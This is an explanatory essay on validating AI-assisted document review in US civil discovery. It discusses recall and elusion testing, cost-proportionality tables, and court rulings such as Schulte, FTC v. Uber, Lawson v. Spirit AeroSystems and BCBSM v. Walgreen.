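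Andrew Peck, the judge in *Da Silva Moore* and now a lawyer at DLA Piper, and his colleague Reema Holz describe *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use of the tool, so the judge didn't rule on it, as Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, also say that she neither declared her approval of AI nor gave the tool extra scrutiny.

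### Why the two rulings are compatible

The judges in *Insulin Pricing* and *Schulte* were answering different questions, which explains why their rulings seem to conflict. In *Insulin Pricing*, Express Scripts had agreed to validate its review and share the results, but the parties needed a judge to settle the method before work began, so the court told Express Scripts how to validate. In *Schulte*, the LinkedIn plaintiffs already had an order covering disclosure and were asking for more than it gave them. The court refused to order disclosure of even an elusion estimate.

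Judge Beeler decided only that the plaintiffs had not shown enough to see LinkedIn's validation results. She did not hold that the company could skip validation. LinkedIn had said it was sampling the tool's decisions, and its lawyers will still have to sign under Rule 26(g). Neither her ruling nor the Uber ruling binds other courts, and local law doesn't explain the difference between them, because the judge who required Uber's disclosures two years earlier also sat in the Northern District of California.

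Without an agreement, the outcome is harder to predict. Berman and colleagues note that judges have long acknowledged a split among courts over how much a party must reveal about its software review.

### Showing a gap that nobody can see

An obvious objection to the rule in *Schulte* is that a requesting party must show that documents are missing before it can see the numbers needed to tell whether any are. ComplexDiscovery calls this an asymmetry, because only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion.

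*Diisocyanates* is good evidence for the objection. The defendants' recall estimates looked adequate, but the plaintiffs could see from the compulsory disclosures that the last batches still contained responsive documents, including customers' complaints about price and supply, and communications between competitors. eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022) reports that Francis considered these documents important enough to recommend that three defendants resume their reviews. If he had made the plaintiffs prove a deficiency before seeing the disclosures, they would have had to do it without the best evidence.

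The usual response is that a requesting party can test a production in other ways. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing it with other sources and looking for missing custodians and email threads. Specific gaps could include a reply without the message it answers, or a three-month period in which an executive apparently sent no email. Witnesses may also mention reports that the production doesn't contain.

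Comparing a production with another source can even give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose the LinkedIn plaintiffs subpoenaed the companies that allegedly received private access to LinkedIn's user data, and obtained 50 responsive emails that those companies had exchanged with LinkedIn's custodians. If LinkedIn had produced only 30 of them, estimated recall would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. That estimate would be hard to dismiss as speculation, and it would also cover documents that the search strings missed, which an elusion estimate for aiR would leave out.

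However, the method doesn't work for purely internal documents. An email between two executives at the same company has no outside copy, and it may matter most. Comparison works best in disputes between businesses that wrote to each other. An employee suing an employer, or a consumer suing a manufacturer, may have almost nothing to compare.

A challenger can also find a gap by asking for another search of the discarded documents, as O2Cool did in *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), a patent case over a fan worn around the neck. After a history of poor email searches, the special master, Philip Favro, had the parties agree to an elusion test. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of about 660,000 discarded documents and found two responsive ones, a rate of 0.08%. The search O2Cool then requested returned 28 documents, all relevant. A second search found 18 more, which Deal Genius did not want to produce.

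Favro ordered it to produce them because they were relevant and producing 18 documents was hardly a burden. In Sidley's account, he also thought the 28 documents cast doubt on the elusion test, because none of them had appeared in the sample. That inference is weak, since a random sample of that size had only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of the 28. The elusion rate of 0.08% implied that about 530 relevant documents remained, so it did not show that little was missing. With only two relevant documents in the sample, the real number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000, and finding 46 of them was consistent with the test.

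O2Cool had help that many challengers lack, because an agreed order already required the test and the other side was willing to run the first extra search. But a request for one more search is specific and inexpensive to carry out, and a judge may grant it more readily than a request for an audit.

*FTC v. Uber*, a separate case from the passenger litigation, addressed the circularity more directly in a ruling from the same district one day after the filing of *Schulte*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and antitrust agency, expected Uber to produce about 72,000 documents and called that "shockingly low". Uber expected about 156,000. About 10% of the documents under review were responsive. Uber blamed broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly.

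Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to produce 300 randomly chosen, unprivileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive when they first trained the software. He wrote that there was "no real way to answer" the question before him "without data". He rejected the argument that producing the documents would expose the lawyers' private thinking, since the same reasoning would protect the responsive documents and leave nothing to produce. But he refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the production deadline was 11 days away, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026).

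A sample of just 300 rejected documents can show a good deal about how accurate the reviewers were. Suppose reviewers accepted 300 of the 3,000 documents in Uber's initial training set and rejected 2,700. If the FTC found no responsive documents in its sample, it could be 95% confident that the reviewers had wrongly rejected no more than about 27, and so had recognised at least about 92% of the responsive documents. If it found 30, the reviewers had probably wrongly rejected about 270 and recognised only a little over half.

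The FTC had not proved a deficiency, as *Taylor* requires, but it had shown a disagreement that only the other side's data could resolve. The judge ordered a sample that would take about six hours to read. Requiring that kind of disagreement seems a better test than asking whether the challenger has already found the gap. It still excludes challenges based only on general distrust of software, and it keeps the burden small. It would not necessarily have helped the LinkedIn plaintiffs, who never identified what was wrong with the strings or with the tool's decisions.

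Disclosing a single figure can also mislead. A producing party that disclosed only the perfect elusion result from the opioid study's managed review would have satisfied a demand like the one in *Schulte* but unintentionally misled its opponent. The counts and the sampled documents are more useful to a challenger than a single figure.

### Writing the disclosure into the protocol

Lawyers on both sides have drawn the same lesson from *Schulte*. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) argues that a party that wants validation figures should negotiate for them at the start, because the 2023 order largely decided the dispute and the plaintiffs had not tried to amend it. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) also advises parties to write specific disclosure requirements into the protocol before discovery begins.

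Some parties agree on validation terms. In litigation against the insurer Cigna, a *Joint Stipulation* (2025) lets the plaintiffs evaluate the company's validation sample and lets Cigna use the same sample in two cases. The parties to a Massachusetts antitrust case couldn't agree, and in July 2026 they asked the court to decide how to validate both the search terms and the software review (*Joint Status Report*, 2026).

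The most detailed example is *James v. Cerebras Systems*, which came from the same district as *Schulte* within about a week of it. The parties agreed to rules for generative AI review that include logs of successive prompt versions and random sampling of the discard set. Without such an agreement, it is unclear whether a party must reveal its prompts. Berman and colleagues note that courts generally protect lawyers' written instructions to human reviewers, but that it is not yet clear whether they will protect prompts or the explanations the AI writes for each decision.

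The Cerebras parties also agreed to a maximum elusion rate of 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). Negotiators should be wary of copying that number, because a party could meet it in the invented collection by discarding every document.

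## How can a recall target be fitted to the needs of a case?

Proportionality depends on what the next documents would add and what they would cost. Relevant documents become more expensive to find as a review goes on, so a party has to estimate the cost of each further step down the ranked list instead of relying on the average for the whole review.

### The price of the next step

Few reviews leave a public record of their prices. One exception is *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc.*, in which Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas went through the invoices line by line. Her October 2020 order shows that most of the first-pass reviewers' time was billed at $55 an hour and that they averaged about 26 documents an hour. She thought this pace reasonable because the files were long and technical and the reviewers also had to mark confidential and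 privileged material. She cited 30 to 100 documents an hour as a common range.

At $55 an hour and 50 documents an hour, reading one document costs $1.10. The table applies that price to the invented collection, with ten reviewers working eight-hour days.

| Increase in recall | More documents to read | More responsive documents | Hours | Reading cost | Cost per extra responsive document | Time |
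|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | 7,000 | 2,000 | 140 | $7,700 | $3.85 | 2 days |
| 80% to 90% | 23,000 | 2,000 | 460 | $25,300 | $12.65 | 6 days |
| 90% to 95% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $55,000 | $55 | 2½ weeks |
| 95% to 100% | 900,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 | $990,000 | $990 | 45 weeks |

At the *Lawson* reviewers' pace, the hours, costs and times would nearly double.

Reading is only part of the expense. In *Lawson*, the company's law firms spent about 650 hours on a second-level review, checking documents for responsiveness, privilege and confidentiality before producing them. At the rates the judge allowed, that comes to roughly $188,000 for 9,128 responsive documents, or about $20 each. This cost depends on the number of responsive documents found, so the amount per document hardly changes from one step to the next. With it included, each extra responsive document costs about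 $24, $33, $75 and $1,010 at the four successive steps. Reading costs alone rise fourteenfold between the first step and the third, but the full cost only triples. Raising the target from 80% to 90% therefore adds documents that cost about a third more each than those in the previous step.

Whether $33 per extra document is too much depends on the stakes. Raising recall from 80% to 90% costs about $65,000 and finds 2,000 more relevant documents. In a case worth $5 million, that pays for itself on average if there is more than about a 1.3% chance that one of those documents will change the whole result. In a case worth $500,000, the chance has to exceed 13%. Raising recall from 95% to 100% costs about $1 million, twice what the smaller case is worth. Nobody can look these probabilities up, and Rule 26(b)(1) also requires weighing factors that have no price, such as the public importance of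 the issues. But the calculation gives the parties a specific question to argue about, which is whether the next 2,000 documents are likely to contain anything new.

Delay is also a factor. Six working days seldom matter unless a witness is due to testify that week. The 2½ weeks needed to go from 90% to 95% might matter if a deadline is close, and the 45 weeks needed to find the rest would delay almost any case. The company that held the data in *Lawson* also charged about $7,800 a month to keep it available.

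### What generative AI makes cheaper

The sums Judge Mitchell allowed in *Lawson* suggest that a machine that reads documents cheaply would save less than a 2012 RAND survey implies. The survey put review at roughly 73% of the cost of a production, which would let such a machine remove most of the bill.

| Expense | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass reading | $172,344 | 23% |
| Training, supervising and supporting the reviewers | $43,085 | 6% |
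| Project management | $62,572 | 8% |
| Processing, hosting and producing the data | $171,999 | 23% |
| Law firms' fees | $304,030 | 40% |

The categories in the two sets of shares don't match exactly. The law firms' fees cover the privilege log and some of the disputes over the review as well as the second-level reading, and the award excludes what the company spent before the software review began. Still, a free tool that did all the first-pass reading would have saved 23% of this bill, plus some of the cost of supervision.

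Current prices are hard to pin down. Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) drew 47 responses between August and November 2026. Of the 23 respondents who gave per-document price ranges for both generative AI review and on-site attorney review, 18 put the AI's range entirely below the attorneys', three gave ranges that met at 50 cents, and none put the AI clearly higher. The answers consistently suggest that AI review is cheaper, but the sample is small and the prices are practitioners' own reports. Some respondents also have ties to Robinson's publication or to the review company that employs him. Robinson warns that the ranges exclude human checking and the handling of documents the software can't process.

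Fifty cents is a convenient price to test. If a party used the AI instead of first-pass reviewers for the same three steps, the costs would be as follows.

| Increase in recall | Reading by people | Reading by AI at 50 cents | Second-level review | Full cost per extra responsive document, people | Full cost per extra responsive document, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | $7,700 | $3,500 | $40,000 | $24 | $22 |
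| 80% to 90% | $25,300 | $11,500 | $40,000 | $33 | $26 |
| 90% to 95% | $55,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $75 | $45 |

The AI saves the most money where responsive documents are rare, so it strengthens the case for a higher recall target. But the cost can't fall much below $20 a document while lawyers still check for privilege.

That table also assumes that the AI makes no mistakes. In the opioid study, the tool accepted 88% of the responsive documents and 17% of the others. At those rates, it would pass on about 5,300 of the 23,000 documents in the middle step, and about 3,600 of those would be irrelevant. Contract reviewers could remove them for about $5,900, but that would cut the saving on reading from $13,800 to $7,900 and reintroduce reviewer errors. If the producing party skipped this check and its lawyers screened only for privilege, the 3,600 irrelevant documents would go to the requesting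 party, which would pay to read them instead.

The way vendors charge matters as much as the rate. Cormack and Grossman note that the cost of continuous active learning depends mainly on the number of responsive documents and hardly at all on the size of the collection. When a vendor charges per document, the cost grows with the collection. Having an AI label all 1,000,000 documents at 50 cents each would cost $500,000, whereas reviewers guided by active learning could reach 90% recall by reading 50,000 documents for $55,000. The AI would have to cost less than 5.5 cents a document to be cheaper on the first pass. A party paying by the document has a strong reason to filter by keyword first, as LinkedIn did, but that filter may miss more responsive documents than the AI does.

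### *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*

Larry Lawson was chief executive of Spirit, which makes large aircraft parts. After he retired, he advised an investment firm, Elliott, that was trying to replace directors of another manufacturer, Arconic. Spirit decided that this breached his promise not to compete and stopped paying his retirement benefits. He sued for between $39 million and $53 million, and Elliott paid for the lawsuit. Much of the case depended on whether Spirit and Arconic were in the same business.

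Lawson asked Spirit to search the files of 69 people. Judge Mitchell limited him to ten, and he included only three of the eleven people Spirit had named as most likely to have useful documents. He also sent 803 search terms. Judge Mitchell told the parties to refine the terms until about 85% of the documents they returned were responsive, which is a target for precision. Samples were 15% responsive, then 7.8%, then 5.1%. After that, the parties gave up on the terms and, at Lawson's urging, used continuous active learning on the 322,000 documents that matched his latest list of terms.

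The parties had not agreed on a recall target when, two months into the review, Spirit announced that it would stop at 65%. Lawson replied that 75% to 85% was typical. Spirit estimated that going from 65% to 85% would cost up to $35,000 more. With about 10,700 responsive documents in the set, that is up to about $16 for each additional one found. Spirit eventually went to 85%.

By then reviewers had marked another 800 documents as responsive, and Lawson wanted those too. Spirit estimated that second-level review and production of these documents, which the search had already found, would cost $30,000 to $40,000, or $38 to $50 each. Judge Mitchell asked whether Lawson would pay, and he refused at once. Her order of April 9, *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2020), denied his request. She found it telling that he called the documents critical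 but would not cover the cost. She overstated the request when she described it as a demand for 100% recall, since the 800 documents would have raised recall only to about 92%.

In June 2020, in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas made Lawson pay for the whole software review. The producing party usually pays, but Rule 26(c) lets a judge allocate expenses for good cause to protect a party from undue burden. In her order, the judge went through the proportionality considerations one at a time.

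| Consideration | What Judge Mitchell found |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | A private contract dispute with no wider public effect, which weighed against extensive discovery |
| Amount at stake | $600,000 was not necessarily unreasonable against $39 million or more, but Spirit had already paid for other searches on the same subject |
| Access to information | Neutral, because Spirit had produced much of it already and both sides could seek Arconic's documents |
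| Resources | Neutral, because Elliott was funding Lawson |
| Importance of the discovery | Marginal, because Lawson could not explain what the documents added |
| Burden against benefit | The process had become disproportionate |

The final award was $754,029, or about $83 for each of the 9,128 responsive documents. When Lawson later asked the court to decide the case without a trial, he attached 95 exhibits. One came from the software review, and it concerned when he had begun to think about retiring. An exhibit count is a crude measure, since documents also help lawyers prepare to question witnesses, but one exhibit from 9,128 documents is a very poor result. In November 2020, District Judge Eric Melgren of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas upheld the order in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc.* and rejected Lawson's argument that some useful finds had justified the expense.

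The review reached the high end of the recall range Lawson had asked for, but it was still close to worthless to him. Spirit had interviewed its employees and produced about 4,700 documents from targeted searches. Spirit could cite these documents part by part in a list of 49 products that it said both companies made. Choosing the right people's files mattered far more in this case than a difference of ten or twenty points in recall.

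The judge's test of willingness to pay is sensible when the requesting party has money, as Lawson did with Elliott behind him, but it would be a bad test for a dismissed warehouse worker, who might refuse to pay $40,000 for documents worth ten times that to the case. The rule-makers also wrote in their note to the 2015 amendment that cost-shifting should not become common practice.

### Why the count is not enough

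Recall counts every responsive document equally, so it doesn't measure how important the missed documents are. The 4,000 documents that the hypothetical review misses at 80% recall could all be copies of emails that the other side already has, or they could include the one letter that decides the case.

Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 responsive documents really matter, and that the review is as likely to find each of them as any other responsive document. The chance that it finds all 20 is about 1% at 80% recall, 12% at 90%, and 36% at 95%. The review may be more likely to find important documents than others, because they often discuss the dispute directly. It may also be less likely to find them, if the people who wrote them were guarded.

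Samples usually contain too few important documents to measure recall for them separately with any precision. If a tenth of responsive documents are important, a sample with 40 responsive documents has about four important ones. A review that found three of the four would have an estimated recall of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. So somebody has to read the missed documents and judge what they add.

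### *BCBSM v. Walgreen*

Maura Grossman designed a test in *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, in the Northern District of Illinois, partly to fit a recall target to the needs of the case. A group of Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers had accused the pharmacy chain Walgreens of overcharging for prescription drugs. *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (Boehning and Toal, 2026) reports that the insurers trained a model, ran it over nearly three million documents and had people review about 103,000. In August 2022 the insurers declared their production substantially complete, having produced fewer than 18,000 documents.

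Walgreens doubted this because it believed that some of the same insurers had produced 140,000 documents in a similar lawsuit against CVS. By November it could name documents from that case that it had not received. The insurers conceded that these had scored below the model's cut-off, which eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions* (2026) gives as 64 points. They loosened the model, produced more than 280,000 further documents, and in March 2023 again said they were finished.

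The court appointed Grossman as special master that May. Walgreens proposed a diagnostic test that would have required the insurers to review 86,072 documents, and she rejected it as too burdensome. According to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023), her version used eight random samples totalling 6,000 documents. Lawyers who knew the case judged them blind, as in *Broiler Chicken*, and a declarant had to swear to it. At 50 documents an hour, this cut the review time from about 1,700 hours to 120. The insurers also had to answer 35 requests for information, mainly about how many responsive documents they had expected to find.

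The accompanying worksheet, as quoted by Ahmadia and colleagues, was meant to estimate the "quantity and quality (i.e., materiality)" of the documents found and missed, and to suggest the source of any inadequacy. Grossman ran the calculations separately for the original collection before and after August 22, for the supplemental collection and for everything combined. In an email to the lawyers that later became a court exhibit, she noted that the figures in the insurers' letters did not match the insurers' own spreadsheets, though she thought the differences immaterial (Grossman, 2024). She also offered to meet the parties to explain her summary tables, which suggests that the results of a detailed test need expert explanation.

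She found a "huge discrepancy" between the number of responsive documents the insurers had expected and the number they had produced. The insurers had also narrowed their definition of responsiveness partway through, and they described some of the unproduced documents as "material misses". Under the January 2024 plan, Walgreens' lawyers coded samples of the insurers' documents using the insurers' original definition, and the insurers retrained their model only on those coding decisions. The plan also covered thirteen more people's files, according to eDiscovery Today's *Remediation Protocol Devised by Special Master to Supplement Plaintiff Productions* (2024). By February 2025 the plan had turned up another 77,003 responsive documents.

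Handing the coding to the opponent is a drastic step, because the requesting party gains by reading its own requests broadly. The insurers accused Walgreens of marking too much as responsive, but the judge rejected this as an attempt to reopen the definition. Walgreens had asked for $4.1 million to cover the cost of the remedy, but the judge awarded only its expenses for the motion that had started the inquiry. Law360's *BCBSM, Inc. et al v. Walgreen Co. et al* reports that these came to more than $392,000. *Late Emails Undercut BCBS Pricing Suit, Walgreens Says* (Wood, 2026) reports that Walgreens was seeking sanctions again in July 2026, alleging that one insurer and its subsidiary had failed to produce key emails.

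### Producing in phases

A party can also postpone the decision about recall until both sides have seen some documents. In the invented case, it might produce the responsive documents from the 27,000 top-ranked documents, which gives 80% recall, and then draw a random sample of 300 from the next 23,000. About 26 of the 300 would be responsive. Reading the sample would take six hours, and the requesting party could then say whether any of the 26 adds anything to what it already has.

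If five of them do, that stretch of the list probably holds about 380 documents worth having, each costing roughly $170 for reading and second-level review. If none does, the parties have a good reason to stop, although at 95% confidence up to about 11% of the 2,000 responsive documents in that stretch, or some 220, could still matter.

Discovery can be phased by person and subject as well as by document rank. Under Judge Mitchell's first plan in *Lawson*, Lawson would name up to seven categories of documents, Spirit would list the three people most likely to have documents in each category and explain why, and Lawson would choose five people, then five more a week later. A week was too short for him to learn anything from the first five, so the plan would have worked better if he had received their documents before choosing the rest.

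Each side can abuse the arrangement. A producing party can put its least important files first and hope the case settles before it has to produce the rest, while a requesting party can call every document in a sample important. Letting the requesting party choose the order deals with the first problem. Requiring it to explain what each document adds to those it already has helps with the second.

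### What a workable agreement specifies

The original agreement in *Lawson* didn't mention software review or recall, so the parties had to argue about the target while costs rose. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) aims to prevent such disputes, which it attributes to distrust. Producing parties fear that if they use software, they will have to make concessions nobody would ask for in a manual review, and requesting parties find that even modest questions about effectiveness are treated with suspicion. The protocol treats documents excluded by search terms separately from those excluded in the review, and requires numerical and qualitative checks of both.

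Whatever model the parties start from, five terms do most of the work.

| Term | What suits the producing party | What suits the requesting party | A workable version for the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection measured | Only the documents that reached the software | Everything on the company's systems | All 1,000,000 documents collected from named people, before any keyword filter |
| Target | A point estimate of 70% | A lower bound of 80% | At least 80 of 100 sampled responsive documents found |
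| Sample | Small, from the discard set | Large, from every stage | One random sample, drawn after the review ends, large enough to hold 100 responsive documents |
| Judge | The lawyers who ran the review | Its own lawyers | A lawyer who knows the case and works blind, with the requesting party able to challenge decisions on unprivileged documents |
| If the review misses the target | Further talks | An automatic order to start again | Production of the missed documents, repair of the stage that lost them, and one fresh sample |

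The target in the table resolves the choice between point estimates and lower bounds by using a single count to set both. Finding 80 of 100 sampled relevant documents gives an estimate of 80% and a 95% interval that starts just above 70%. A review with a true recall of 75% would pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true recall of 85% would pass about 93% of the time. A careful producing party will therefore aim for 85%, which in the invented collection means reading up to 11,500 more documents at a cost of about $12,700.

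Reading the sample is the expensive part of measuring recall. At 2% richness, reviewers must read about 5,000 randomly chosen documents to find 100 responsive ones, which takes 100 hours. At the $327 an hour that Spirit's law firms charged on average, that costs nearly $33,000, more than the first-pass cost of going from 80% to 90% recall. Stratifying the sample could cut its cost by about half. In a small case, the parties might reasonably accept a sample with 40 responsive documents and a wide confidence interval, and look more closely at whatever the review missed.

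The parties' incentives conflict most over cost, because a requesting party that pays nothing for extra recall has no reason to stop asking for it, and a producing party that pays for all of it has good reason to stop early. An agreement can address this by having the producing party pay the cost of reaching the target and both parties share the cost of going beyond it. The requesting party's share should reflect its means, for the same reason that Judge Mitchell's test is unsuitable for poorer litigants.

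The last term in the table needs the most care, because "continue the review" may be the wrong remedy. Suppose the sample shows that the review found 74 of the 100 responsive documents. Of the 26 it missed, reviewers had read and rejected 15, the software had ranked 8 below the cut-off, and the keyword filter had removed 3. Reading further down the ranked list could recover 8 at most, and the same reviewers would probably reject some of those. The agreement should require the party to recheck the rejected documents before reading further.
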